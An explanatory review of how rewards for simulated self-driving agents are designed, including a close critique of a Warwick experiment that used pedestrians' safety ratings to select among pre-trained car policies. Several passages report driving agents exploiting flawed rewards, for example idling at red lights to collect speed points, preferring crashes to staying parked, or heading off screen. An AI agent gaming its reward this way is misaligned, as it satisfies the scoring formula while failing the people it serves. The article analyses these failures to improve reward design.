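# Human feedback in the reward of simulated self-driving agents, and whether the learned reward transfers

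## What does it mean to put human feedback into a driving agent's reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers train self-driving agents this way mostly in simulators, because an untrained agent crashes often. Someone has to choose the formula that calculates the reward. Putting human feedback into the reward means using people's reactions to the driving, such as a pedestrian's safety rating or a passenger's grab at the wheel, to set part of the formula that an engineer would otherwise have guessed.

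Take a car approaching a person who is crossing the road. The simulator, a program that stands in for the street and everything on it, holds a *state*: where the car is and how fast it is going, where the pedestrian is and which way they are walking. The agent picks an *action*, such as braking or steering left. The simulator works out the next state from its *dynamics*, the rules for how the state changes in response to actions, and the *reward function* turns the step into a single number. The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its *policy*. One run, ending perhaps when the car reaches its destination or hits someone, is an episode. The record of its states and actions is a trajectory, written τ, and the sum of the rewards along it is the *return*:

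$$G(\tau) = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Most driving systems also discount later rewards, multiplying them by about 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) gives a compact example of a reward, in which the agent being trained is a pedestrian. The agent gains 40 points for reaching the far pavement and 0.05 for each 1% of the crossing covered. It loses 3 points for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle and 120 for being hit. A clean crossing therefore scores 45, a crossing with one close pass scores 42, and a crossing that ends in a collision halfway across scores −117.5. The progress points are meant to help the agent learn before it has ever reached the other side. This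 is an example of *reward shaping*, which means adding or altering reward terms to guide learning towards wanted behaviour.

### Why the formula is hard to write

If a car's reward only penalises collisions, its best strategy is often to stand still, because it earns no points for moving forward. *DriveMind* (2025) reports this result for such a reward, which it includes among its baselines. The designer can add a penalty for lost time, but then a car stuck behind an obstacle may do better by driving into it, because the penalties for waiting can add up to more than the penalty for the crash.

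In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the rewards they reviewed add these terms up, with or without weights. An unweighted sum gives safety no priority over progress. Weights can give it priority, but the reviewers found no intuitive guide to setting them, and the best weights may change from one manoeuvre to the next. The individual terms are crude too. The simplest safety term deducts as much for a slow scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, and nine of the reviewed papers left out comfort.

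Shaping can also teach unwanted behavior. Points for staying near the middle of the lane quickly teach a car to keep to the road, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that, combined with safety terms, they can leave the car following slow traffic indefinitely. In *CaRL* (2025), Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues retrained Roach, an earlier driving agent for the CARLA simulator, whose reward includes points for matching a desired speed. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car collects points for as long as the light stays red. CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and the policy sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the behavior eventually disappeared, though the finished policies still slowed down when approaching green lights.

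One safe way to shape a reward is to add a term equal to the change in some score of the state. The agent then loses by backing away from the goal whatever it gained by approaching it, and driving in circles earns it nothing extra. Done properly, this shaping does not change which policies are best. But the guarantee assumes that the designer is adding the term to a "true" reward, and nobody has written one down for driving.

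In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022) attribute the difficulty of designing a reward for driving to four features of the task. Driving has many outcomes that matter, from travel time to wear on the vehicle. It affects many people, and how much each person's interests count depends on the place and situation. There is no rigorous way to tell how well a candidate reward matches those interests. And much of a drive's value comes only at its end, which makes it very tempting to add intermediate rewards as hints.

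### Eight checks on published rewards

The same study is the most careful audit of driving rewards in this literature. Knox and colleagues took 19 publications, mainly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied 10 of them closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers had left out. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward is flawed, and failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

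| Check | What the designer looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers clearly shaped the reward; none of the 8 among them studied closely separated the shaping from the true reward |
| Preference order | Two drives that people rank one way and the returns rank the other | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
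| Risk tolerance | The crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
| Loopholes | Bad habits in trained policies that raise the return | No catastrophic case; one racing agent kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but that no term measures | All 10 lacked at least one |
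| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same harm | No count; a penalty for collisions beside one for repair costs would be an example |
| Trial-and-error design | Rewards tuned until the agent drives acceptably | All 8 teams that described their process worked this way |
| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discounting, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

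The second check is to add up the rewards for different outcomes. The reward in the original CARLA paper gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 per km/h of speed gained, and deducts 2 for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Suppose a car on a 1 km route drives well for half the distance, then leaves its lane at 60 km/h and is destroyed in a crash. Its return is 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501. A car that stays parked gets 0, and one that finishes the route gets 1,003. A perfect learner would therefore choose a certain crash over staying parked. Discounting doesn't fix this, because the car earns the points for progress before it crashes.

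Two of the nine rewards did rank a crash below staying parked, and for these the third check matters. One came from Isele and colleagues, who trained a car to get across an intersection. It deducts 0.01 per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for success. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of −10.1 for a crash halfway, −1 for sitting still until time runs out, and 0.8 for success. Let p be the chance of success at which setting out and sitting still are worth the same:

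$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.83$$

So this reward favours driving even when one attempt in six ends in a collision. At that break-even point, the car completes roughly five trips of about 20 metres for each crash. Counting half the route for the failed trip, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

By the same arithmetic, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 90,000 to require 1,000 km between collisions. An agent that still drives badly would then correctly learn that it should not drive. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that is already competent, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

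Their figures are estimates, because they assumed a route length where a paper gave none and left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards hardly apply. The margins are wide enough that none of this changes the overall conclusion, at least for the papers they examined, which date from 2020 or earlier.

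Newer rewards still have this problem. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, still describes reliance on sparse or poorly shaped rewards as pervasive. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward that sums progress, speed, lane position and a final bonus or penalty. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares a minimal reward (goal, collisions, leaving the road) with one that also includes comfort, speed and lane-keeping terms.

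Jaeger and colleagues removed the most terms from the reward. At each step, their agent earns the percentage of the route it completes. Lesser faults such as speeding reduce that amount, and a collision ends the episode with a deduction of 1. A route is worth only 100 points, so waiting at lights can't add to the total. On CARLA's driving score (route completion, marked down for each infraction), the simple reward scored 21 with small training batches, against 34 for Roach's reward. With batches four times as large, it scored 38, while Roach's fell to 2. The simple reward is an improvement, but it fails the second check because a crash halfway along the route earns about 49 points and staying parked earns none. That is harmless on a benchmark where the car has to set out anyway, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to drive in fog.

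### Whose judgement, and in what form

According to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a broad review, people can easily tell whether a piece of driving is safe and comfortable, but defining safety and comfort precisely in a reward is extremely hard. This is the basic argument for using human feedback.

People can give feedback in several forms. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White et al., 2024) defines a rating as a person's score for one piece of behaviour by itself. In a preference comparison, a person sees two pieces of driving and says which is better. Researchers often use these answers to train a reward model, which predicts how good people would find driving they have not seen. In a takeover, a human seizes control from the agent. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes work in which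 people correct a car this way during its training. Feedback can also come from involuntary reactions. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* proposes replacing manual rankings with electroencephalography, a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

Designers must also choose whose feedback to use. In *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, Fox and Ludvig (2024) asked pedestrians. In their experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 people rated a simulated car, and the experiment used their ratings to select the next car's reward. *Comfort Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning with In-Situ Human Feedback* (2022) instead uses passengers' reactions during the ride to adjust how the car handles its speed. The car's driving also affects other drivers, most obviously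 the one behind it.

These people will not always agree. At the crossing, a pedestrian may want the car to slow down early and obviously, while the passenger is in a hurry and the driver behind does not expect the braking. Fox and Ludvig describe passengers' and pedestrians' preferences as competing and say that a designer should consider both. Sometimes the two groups want the same thing, since late braking can also frighten a passenger, even when the stop is safe. But a reward built only on pedestrians' ratings contains no direct information about the passenger. In the audit's terms, this is a missing attribute, and collecting more ratings from pedestrians will not supply it.

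A reward learned from people still needs to be checked. Knox and colleagues point out that all their checks apply directly to learned rewards except the one on trial-and-error design, and even there the risk of tuning a reward too closely to one setting may remain. They also note that measuring how good a learned reward is would require already knowing the true one, a problem with no neat solution. If people's ratings only set the weights on terms that an engineer chose, those terms limit what the ratings can express.

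### What could carry over to another setting

Suppose human feedback has taught a car to behave well at a simulated crossing. A developer who wants the same on other roads has three options. The first is to copy the *policy*, using the trained driver unchanged. The second is reward transfer, which keeps the learned *reward* and uses it to train a new driver on the new roads. The third is to reuse only the *procedure*, collecting new people's judgements of the new car and learning a new reward from them.

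If the policy, the reward or the procedure for learning the reward transfers, the others may not. A policy moved to a heavier car with a longer stopping distance may brake too late, although the reward still scores late braking correctly and could train a better driver. Conversely, a policy that learned to stop for pedestrians in one simulator may still stop for them in another, while a new agent trained there on the same reward finds a loophole that the first simulator did not have. For example, how much reward an agent gained by waiting at traffic lights depended on how long CARLA's lights stay red. The procedure might please people in two cities by producing a different reward for each. That would be good evidence for the procedure, but also a reason to doubt that either reward would work unchanged in the other city.

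Jaeger and colleagues give a clear example of transfer with a hand-written reward. After working in CARLA, they trained a new policy in nuPlan, a simulator that replays recorded everyday traffic, with minimal changes to their method. The policy scored 91.3 when the surrounding traffic followed the recording and 90.6 when it could react, the best result among learned planners. The reward design and training method worked in both simulators, but the result doesn't show how the CARLA-trained policy would have driven in nuPlan, and the scores came from a benchmark formula rather than human judgments. To run a similar test on a reward learned from people, researchers would have to freeze the reward, use it to train a new driver in the new setting, and then ask people there what they think of the driving.

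## How can a pedestrian's rating change the car's reward?

In Fox and Ludvig's experiment, a participant plays a pedestrian at a simulated crossing and gives the car three safety ratings. The software then loads another car, which the researchers trained beforehand on a slightly different reward. It uses the ratings to choose between existing rewards, not to train the car. How well this works depends on the rule that connects a rating to a reward, and the published version of that rule doesn't match the description around it.

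### The crossing and the driver

Fox and Ludvig built their simulator in Pygame, a set of Python modules for writing video games. Its world is a grid of 640 by 480 pixels with a car, a pedestrian, a horizontal road and a vertical road. The car has to cross the screen from left to right or from right to left. Participants see ordinary game graphics and steer the pedestrian with the keyboard. During training there are no graphics, and the agent receives only the rectangles that the car and the pedestrian occupy and the coordinates of its goal.

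On his research page at Warwick, Richard Fox explains why he wanted people to control the pedestrian instead of just watching. If a car always gives way once the risk reaches a certain level, a pedestrian can safely take the right of way every time by stepping out and raising the risk. He proposes treating this as a Stackelberg game, in which the car commits to an action and the pedestrian then makes the best response. Letting participants control the pedestrian would show how far they exploit the car and whether they act the way they report.

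At each time step the agent chooses one of 25 actions. It can stay where it is or move in any of eight compass directions at 1, 2 or 3 pixels per step. Unlike a real car, the simulated car can stop from full speed or reverse direction in a single step, so the agent has no braking distance to learn.

The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates, for each action, the total reward the agent will receive if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. The trained agent picks the action with the highest estimate. During training, the program compares the estimate for the action taken with the reward received plus the best estimate for the new state, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. Simpler methods keep these estimates in a table, but the table would be too large here because the car alone has 307,200 possible positions, and the car and pedestrian together have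 about 94 billion. Fox and Ludvig otherwise wanted the simplest method available, so they could trace a change in the driving to a change in the reward.

### The reward before anyone rates the car

At each step the reward adds up three terms, each between 0 and 1, and subtracts 3:

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{max}} + \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta_{max}}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{2\pi}\right) - 3$$

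Here v is the car's speed, δ is its distance from the goal and Δ is the change in its heading, in radians. The speed term reaches 1 at full speed, the distance term at the goal and the heading term when the car drives straight. Fox and Ludvig took these three aspects from a pilot experiment in which people judged a vehicle's behaviour. Subtracting 3 keeps the reward at or below zero, so the agent does better by finishing early.

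For a car at speed 2 out of 3, halfway to its goal and turning by π/4 (45 degrees), the reward is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{7}{8} - 3 = -0.958$$

The car loses 0.333 points for its speed, 0.5 for the remaining distance and 0.125 for the turn. Speed matters more over a whole trip than in a single step, because a slower car takes more steps to arrive and loses points for distance at each one. On a straight trip of 640 pixels, a car at full speed needs about 213 steps and loses about 107 points. At the slowest speed, it needs 640 steps and loses about 747 points. A car that stands still for the longest possible episode, 641 steps, loses about 1,280 points.

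These numbers help explain why the cars often drove off the screen in early tests. Leaving the screen ended the episode, so the car stopped losing points. A car that heads for the edge from halfway up the screen loses roughly 80 points in about 80 steps, which is less than it would lose by driving properly to the goal. Driving to the goal is better only because of the bonus for arriving, which an untrained agent has never received.

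The researchers could have added a penalty for leaving the screen, but they worried that changing the reward further would obscure the behaviour they were after. They used *action masking* instead. In every state, the simulator restricts the agent to a list of valid actions, which excludes any move that would take the car off the screen. Stable Baselines3, the software library they used for training, had no DQN with this feature, so they modified it. The mask keeps the car on the screen without changing the reward, but this leaves the reward incomplete by itself. An agent trained on the same reward in a simulator without the mask could easily learn to drive off the screen.

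The end of an episode has its own rewards. Reaching the goal earns a positive bonus, which Fox and Ludvig describe in two ways. In one, the bonus brings the total for any successful trip to exactly 0. In the other, it equals the smallest loss with which a car can reach the goal, so only the best route totals 0. Leaving discounting aside, the first version makes a fast, smooth trip worth no more than a slow, crooked one, so changing the three terms would not change which successful trip is best. With a fixed bonus of about 107, the fast straight trip totals 0 and the slow one about −640. The ratings can therefore have much effect only if the bonus is fixed in this way.

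Hitting the pedestrian ends the episode with a penalty that Fox and Ludvig call large and write as −∞. This ranks a crash below standing still, unlike most of the rewards in Knox and colleagues' audit. Taken literally, an infinite penalty gives a car that hits someone once in a million trips the same average return, −∞, as a car that hits someone on every other trip. Fox and Ludvig argue that the infinity causes no trouble in training, because the pedestrian moves at most 2 pixels per step and the car can move 3, so some action always avoids the collision. This shows that a safe policy exists, but an untrained agent will still hit the pedestrian while it explores. The gap between estimate and reward is then infinite, which is the problem they wanted to avoid.

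A smaller puzzle is that Fox and Ludvig give the range of Δ in the steering term as 0 to 2π, although no turn needs to be larger than π, since a turn of 315 degrees one way is a turn of 45 degrees the other way. If the simulator measured turns in one direction only, a 45-degree turn to one side would lose the car 1/8 of a point and the same turn to the other side would lose it 7/8.

No term in the reward measures how close the car comes to the pedestrian. A car can pass one pixel in front of someone and lose no reward, as long as the two don't touch. Fox had tried such a term in an earlier project, where 136 people judged a DQN car in a different simulator, SMARTS, under slight variations of a filter that lowered the reward near the pedestrian. In the audit's terms, distance to the pedestrian is a missing attribute of the later reward, and probably the one a pedestrian cares about most.

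### From three ratings to one of 125 cars

Each encounter lasts between 10 and 25 seconds. Afterwards the participant rates the safety of the car's speed, position and steering, each from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe). Each rating sets a parameter, θ, for the matching term of the reward. This parameter appears in the formula as the term's *utility exponent*, the power to which the formula raises the term:

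$$U = \left(\frac{v}{v_{max}}\right)^{\theta_v} + \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta_{max}}\right)^{\theta_\delta} + \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{2\pi}\right)^{\theta_\Delta} - 3$$

With all three exponents at 1, this is the original reward, which Fox and Ludvig call linear. For the same car as before, raising only the steering exponent to 2 turns 7/8 into 0.766 and lowers the reward from −0.958 to −1.068. Lowering that exponent to 1/2 instead turns 7/8 into 0.935 and raises the reward to −0.898. The penalty for the 45-degree turn, 0.125 in the linear reward, becomes 0.234 with an exponent of 2 and 0.065 with 1/2. So an agent has more reason to drive straight if it trains with an exponent of 2, and less if it trains with 1/2.

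The exponents change how much the agent loses by falling short on each term, and therefore how much it will give up on one term to gain on another. As long as they are positive, they never change what is best on each term, so full speed, reaching the goal and a straight course still score 1.

This limits what a pedestrian can ask for. A speed rating of −3 doesn't show whether the pedestrian found the car too fast or too slow. If it was too fast, no positive exponent will make speed 2 score higher than speed 3. The closest option is an exponent below 1, which reduces the penalty for slow driving. With an exponent of 1/2, a car at speed 1 loses 0.423 points per step compared with full speed, instead of the 0.667 it loses with an exponent of 1. The position rating sets the exponent on the car's distance from its own goal, but a pedestrian judging whether the car's position was safe may well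 be thinking of the distance between the car and themselves.

Fox and Ludvig turn ratings into parameters by dividing the scale from −3 to +3 into five bins, each 1.2 points wide, numbered −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Participants answer in whole numbers, so +2 and +3 fall in the same bin, as do −2 and −3. Three ratings with five bins each give 125 combinations. If a participant rates the speed 0, the position −1 and the steering −3, the car they meet next has the parameters 0, −1 and −2.

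Fox and Ludvig trained a car for every combination before the experiment began. They first trained the linear car for 1.5 million episodes, then used it as the starting point for the others, each of which trained for a further fixed number of episodes. This much training could not fit into a session of at most 30 minutes. Since the cars already existed, the software only had to look up the right one, and the car seemed to the participant to adapt at once.

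The number of cars grows quickly as reward terms are added. A fourth term, for the gap between car and pedestrian, would bring it to 625, and a fifth to 3,125. Fox and Ludvig suggest that training during the session may be possible with enough computing power. They deliberately left the policies partly trained, so a participant's rating reflects both the reward and the unfinished training. Two cars with different exponents might drive differently mainly because one had learned more of its task.

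The utility function only reshapes a formula that the researchers had already written, and the participant's ratings determine which of the 125 shapes comes next. The function doesn't predict anything about people, so it is not a reward model, as Fox and Ludvig point out.

### The printed formula and its description

The following table applies the published rule as written to the example car's steering. The speed and distance terms keep an exponent of 1.

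| Steering rating | Parameter θ | Steering term, (7/8)^θ | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 or −2 | −2 | 1.306 | −0.527 |
| −1 | −1 | 1.143 | −0.690 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.833 |
| +1 | 1 | 0.875 | −0.958 |
| +2 or +3 | 2 | 0.766 | −1.068 |

The better the rating, the lower the reward. Fox and Ludvig write that higher ratings correspond to increased utility.

The row for a rating of 0 is wrong in another way. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so the steering term becomes a constant and the car loses no reward however sharply it turns. If all three parameters are 0, the reward is 0 at every step, and the car can learn only from the goal and the collision. Yet Fox and Ludvig state that a parameter of 0 restores the linear reward, while in the formula the exponent that does so is 1. They also describe their baseline car as having all parameters set to 0. That car did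 learn from its three terms, since it found the way to the goal much sooner than a comparison car that received a nearly constant reward. So the program that trained it must have handled 0 differently from the printed formula.

Negative exponents cause more problems. Raising x to the power −1 gives 1/x, so a term between 0 and 1 becomes greater than 1, although Fox and Ludvig designed the reward to keep every term within that range. The order also reverses, so a sharper turn gives a larger term. If a pedestrian rated the steering very unsafe, the car would be rewarded for swerving. For the distance term, a car that has covered 1% of its route would get 100 points per step with an exponent of −1 and 10,000 with an exponent of −2, and it would lose most of this as it approached its goal. For a stationary car, the speed term would require dividing by zero. Fox and Ludvig keep the terms slightly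 above zero to prevent numerical errors, but dividing one by such a small number still gives a very large result.

Pairs of exponents such as 2 and 1/2, with 1 in the middle, would avoid these problems. They keep each term between 0 and 1 and preserve its order, and the caption to Fox and Ludvig's graph of the utility function does mention "inversely valued" exponents. But it would still be unclear which exponent a good rating selects. Fox and Ludvig write that positive ratings make the curve convex and negative ratings make it concave, and also that higher ratings raise the utility. No choice of positive exponents makes both statements true. Every positive power maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and a convex curve lies below the straight line between its end points. A convex power such as x² therefore lowers any term between 0 and 1, while a concave one such as √x raises it.

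The direction determines whether a complaint about steering raises or lowers the penalty for turning. If a pedestrian rates the steering −1 and bad ratings select the square root, the next car comes from training in which a 45-degree turn was penalized about half as much as usual. If bad ratings select the square, the turn was penalized almost twice as much. It seems perverse to respond to a complaint about swerving by lowering the penalty instead of raising it.

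Fox and Ludvig justify the utility function differently. They argue that a utility higher than the linear reward increases rewards everywhere and so reinforces the car's present behaviour, whereas a lower utility encourages the agent to try something else. A Q-network probably doesn't learn this way. The agent chooses by comparing actions, so higher rewards reinforce an action only if they increase its lead over the alternatives. For a car that is driving straight, the square root shrinks that lead by about half, because it raises the reward for a 45-degree turn from 0.875 to 0.935 and leaves the reward for going straight at 1.

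The mistake may be in the paper's wording and not in the training. The graph's caption describes concave curves as lowering rewards and convex ones as raising them, and swapping the two words would make most of it a fair description of x² and √x. But we still wouldn't know which curve a good rating selected, or which five exponents the researchers used. Checking the training code would settle both questions. Until someone does, we can tell from the bins which of the 125 labels a participant chose, but not what reward the label stood for.

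### Only the latest rating counts

Fox and Ludvig write that feedback from the previous trial selected the parameters for the next car. Their published conversion formula uses only the latest rating, so ratings don't accumulate. They call the procedure "trial-to-trial utility parameter updates", and although an update can mean adding something to an old value, the formula doesn't include one. A running total would also need a cap, because two ratings of +3 in a row would otherwise call for a parameter of 4, and no such car exists.

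As a result, the participant's rating of the current car also determines which car the software loads next. Suppose the linear car swerves, and the participant rates its steering −1. The software then loads the car with a steering parameter of −1. The participant likes this car and answers +1, so the software replaces it with the +1 car. If the participant dislikes that one and answers −1, the software brings back the car they liked, then replaces it again after the next good rating. The two cars can alternate for as long as the participant answers consistently.

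A car comes back on the next trial only if the participant's ratings match its parameters. The car with −2 for steering keeps coming back as long as the participant rates its steering −2 or −3, so a consistently unhappy participant can keep getting the same car. Of the 125 cars, only the one with +2 on every term can receive top ratings for all three aspects and still come back, but the method does not ensure that it is the best car.

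With a perfectly consistent participant, the sequence must end in either a single car or a repeating cycle, and neither is necessarily good. Real participants are less consistent. Fox and Ludvig describe the feedback as very noisy, and the same car may also behave differently across encounters because the participant walks differently each time. A single careless answer is enough to replace a car that had done well, and the car's earlier ratings have no effect on whether it returns.

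The process also runs only briefly before it restarts. Each participant completes 50 trials in five blocks of ten, and every block starts again with the linear car. The seventh trial of each block shows a car from outside the set, driven either by a researcher or by the policy with the nearly constant reward. The ratings therefore select at most eight cars per block, or 40 per participant, counting repeats. The procedure doesn't try every setting or keep the best one, so it differs from the grid search through the parameters that Fox and Ludvig compare it to.

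Average ratings can still rise without anyone converging on anything. If the linear car is worse than most of its variants, almost any answer other than 0 will bring a better car, so average ratings would rise after the first trial and then level off.

A running total with a cap would have a different flaw. A neutral rating would leave the parameters unchanged and a good one would increase them, so the process would either settle on cars that participants found mediocre or reach the cap. To find a car that a participant likes, the software would have to keep a record of how that person rated each car and return more often to the ones with good ratings. This would also produce a single set of exponents that a researcher could try in another simulator. Fox and Ludvig's procedure doesn't single out any one of the 125 rewards, and the exponents in use at the end of a block depend on the last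 set of ratings that selected a car.

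## Did repeated pedestrian feedback improve the driving?

In Fox and Ludvig's experiment, participants' median safety rating rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten encounters, on a scale from −3 to +3, but the gain faded in later blocks. Fox and Ludvig don't report how the driving changed over the same encounters, and they had no comparison group that met cars chosen at random. The experiment therefore can't establish that the feedback raised the ratings or that the cars drove any better.

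All 124 participants were Warwick students who took part for course credit in groups of up to 12 and were told not to communicate. Each completed 50 trials, for 6,200 encounters in total. Every block of ten trials began with the linear car, and on the seventh trial participants met either a human-driven car or the fixed-reward car, which had trained on the nearly constant reward. After each encounter they also judged how likely it was that a machine was driving. They did not know that their ratings selected the next car.

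### How much the ratings rose

The median speed rating was 0 throughout. Position and steering ratings started at −1, improved right after the first encounter, and then did not improve further. Fox and Ludvig compared the ratings at the start and end of the first block and found a difference (Z = −2.85, p = 0.005). If ratings did not tend to change, a difference at least this large would occur in about one in 200 experiments.

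The size of the gain is harder to pin down. A median of −1.33 can't come from single ratings, because participants answered in whole numbers. It is probably the median of each person's average over all three aspects, including speed, which didn't improve. Such averages move in steps of a third, and the median moved by two steps. The test statistic suggests a smaller change. Fox and Ludvig give standard deviations of 0.77 at the start and 0.92 at the end, so with 124 participants the standard error of the difference would be

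$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77^2 + 0.92^2}{124}} \approx 0.11$$

A Z of 2.85 would then mean that the average rating rose by about 0.3 points, less than half the rise the medians suggest. This calculation assumes a standard comparison of two independent means, but Fox and Ludvig don't say exactly which test they ran. Even going by the medians, the typical rating at the end of the block was on the unsafe side of the scale.

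| Car | Median rating, averaged over the three aspects |
|---|---|
| Linear car at the start of the first block | −1.33 |
| Car at the end of the first block | −0.66 |
| Fixed-reward car | −0.33 |
| All cars driven by agents | −0.67 |
| Cars driven by a researcher | 1.67 |

The human-driven cars were rated far better than any the agents drove, with medians of 1 for speed and 2 for both position and steering. The gap between the linear car and the human-driven ones is 3 points, and the first block closed less than a quarter of it. Fox and Ludvig suggest that people may prefer driving that seems human, but participants disagreed about who was driving these cars. Their guesses formed two clusters, one from people who took good driving as a sign of a machine and one from people who took it as a sign of a human. The high ratings are therefore unlikely to be simply the result of people favoring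 cars they believed were human-driven.

The fixed-reward car had a higher median than the cars at the end of the first block, even though it learned without the three reward terms and nobody's ratings were used to select it. One possible reason is that the fixed reward, unlike the three-term reward, dropped slightly whenever the car left the road.

Fox and Ludvig report a significant difference between the shaped cars (those trained on the three terms) and the fixed-reward car (Z = −4.27, p = 0.00002). They then write that participants saw no discernible difference between the two. They seem to mean that a *poor* shaped car got about the same ratings as a fixed-reward one, but that narrower claim would need its own test.

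Fox and Ludvig also report the same Z and p for a different comparison, between human-driven and agent-driven cars. They then report a Z of 20 for a one-sided test of whether the human-driven cars did better. One-sided and two-sided tests of the same difference use the same statistic, apart from its sign, so −4.27 and 20 can't both be right. Most likely, someone copied −4.27 from the fixed-reward comparison. The human-driven cars clearly did better, since the medians are 2.33 points apart. It is less certain whether the shaped cars differed from the fixed-reward one, and in which direction. Fox and Ludvig have published their anonymised data, so another researcher could rerun the test.

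### Which movements participants rated as unsafe

Participants gave low ratings mainly to erratic cars. They rated steering poorly when cars made frequent, large changes of heading, and position poorly when cars strayed from an efficient path, especially early on. They also gave the worst speed ratings to cars that weren't heading for their goal and the best to cars that hardly left their path, so they were judging more than speed.

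This is a problem for a procedure that assigns each rating to its own reward term. If a participant gives a wandering car a low rating for speed, the software changes the exponent on speed, which may not reduce the wandering.

Much of the wandering probably came from unfinished training. Many cars got close to their destination and then wandered away, typically drifting upward and returning to the centre of the screen. Fox and Ludvig say incomplete training accounts for a considerable part of the gap between the agents and the human drivers. But in their conclusion they describe participants as rating "converged policies", which contradicts their account of the training.

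Fox and Ludvig looked for signs that people who rated a car as safe also acted more confidently in front of it, and found none. They also found no one exploiting the car by stepping out to make it give way. Many participants stopped or lingered, perhaps to watch what the car would do. People may have felt safer without walking differently, particularly when a collision only ends a game, but then the ratings are the only evidence that they felt safer.

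### Other reasons for the ratings to rise

Fox and Ludvig found that erratic driving got worse ratings across the experiment as a whole, so the better-rated cars on later trials plausibly wandered less. But they don't report a direct comparison of the first and tenth cars. A researcher could compare them on measures such as the number of sharp turns, the length of the path and the smallest distance to the pedestrian, or show recordings of both cars to new people in random order.

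Even if the later cars did drive better, feedback may not be the reason. All the variants had trained for longer than the linear car, so almost any replacement gave the participant a car with more training, whatever ratings the participant had given. If the linear car was worse than most of the variants for some other reason, the ratings would also have risen through regression to the mean, because an unusually poor draw tends to be followed by one closer to average. Both explanations fit the timing, since the ratings jumped as soon as participants moved on from the linear car.

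The resets help test these explanations. The linear car returns at trial 11, so each block repeats the experiment from the same starting point. If ratings rose because the replacement cars were better, participants should have seen that improvement in all five blocks. But the final ratings were significantly higher than the first ones only in blocks one and two. This counts equally against longer training as the whole explanation and against the idea that feedback reliably found better cars. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a real gain can fall short of statistical significance, and significant results in only two of the five blocks don't prove that the blocks differed.

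Participants could also have grown used to the cars, an effect psychologists call *habituation*. On the first trial, they were new to the controls, the graphics and the car's strange movements. By the eleventh, they had seen several other odd cars and may have rated the linear car less harshly. Habituation would raise the ratings at the start of later blocks and leave less room for a gain within them. Comparing the linear car's ratings on trials 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 would show how much of this happened, because its policy is identical each time.

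The direction of travel also complicates the comparison between trials. When the shaped cars drove from right to left, they typically covered about three-quarters of the route before their actions seemed to become random. About 75% of the drives went from left to right, although the program should have picked each direction equally often, and Fox and Ludvig could not explain the imbalance. They used only three random seeds, which are the starting values for a program's random choices. If the seed determined the directions, large groups of participants saw the same sequence of directions, and a difference between trial 1 and trial 10 could be partly due to the direction of travel.

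A control group would have distinguished between most of these explanations. Its members would rate the cars as usual, but the software would ignore their ratings and pick the next car at random. If their ratings rose just as much, the feedback would not be responsible for the increase. Another group could meet the same cars, in the same order, as earlier participants whose ratings had selected them. Comparing this group with people whose own ratings determined which cars they met would show whether the procedure adapts to the individual or finds cars that nearly everyone prefers.

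As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Warwick experiment or a version with such controls. Some newer work on other kinds of feedback does include direct comparisons. In *QuickLAP* (2025), for example, a simulated car updates its reward from physical corrections and spoken instructions, and 15 participants preferred its learned behaviour to that of the baseline methods. However, they were acting as users of the car, not as pedestrians.

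### Why the gains may have stopped

Fox and Ludvig offer several explanations for the plateau. The procedure may have found the best driving the available cars could provide. Participants may have lowered their expectations as they got to know the system. The early rise may have been temporary and disappeared as the ratings reached an equilibrium. Or the procedure may have reached a good car and then moved away from it, which lowered the ratings.

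The last of these fits the way the software chooses cars, since it usually replaces a car after a good rating. Lower expectations would fit the pattern across blocks if participants came to rate the linear car more generously. It is harder to argue that the procedure had found the best available car, because each participant met fewer than a third of the 125 cars. The human-driven cars show that much better driving was possible in the simulator, though perhaps none of the 125 policies had learned to drive that well.

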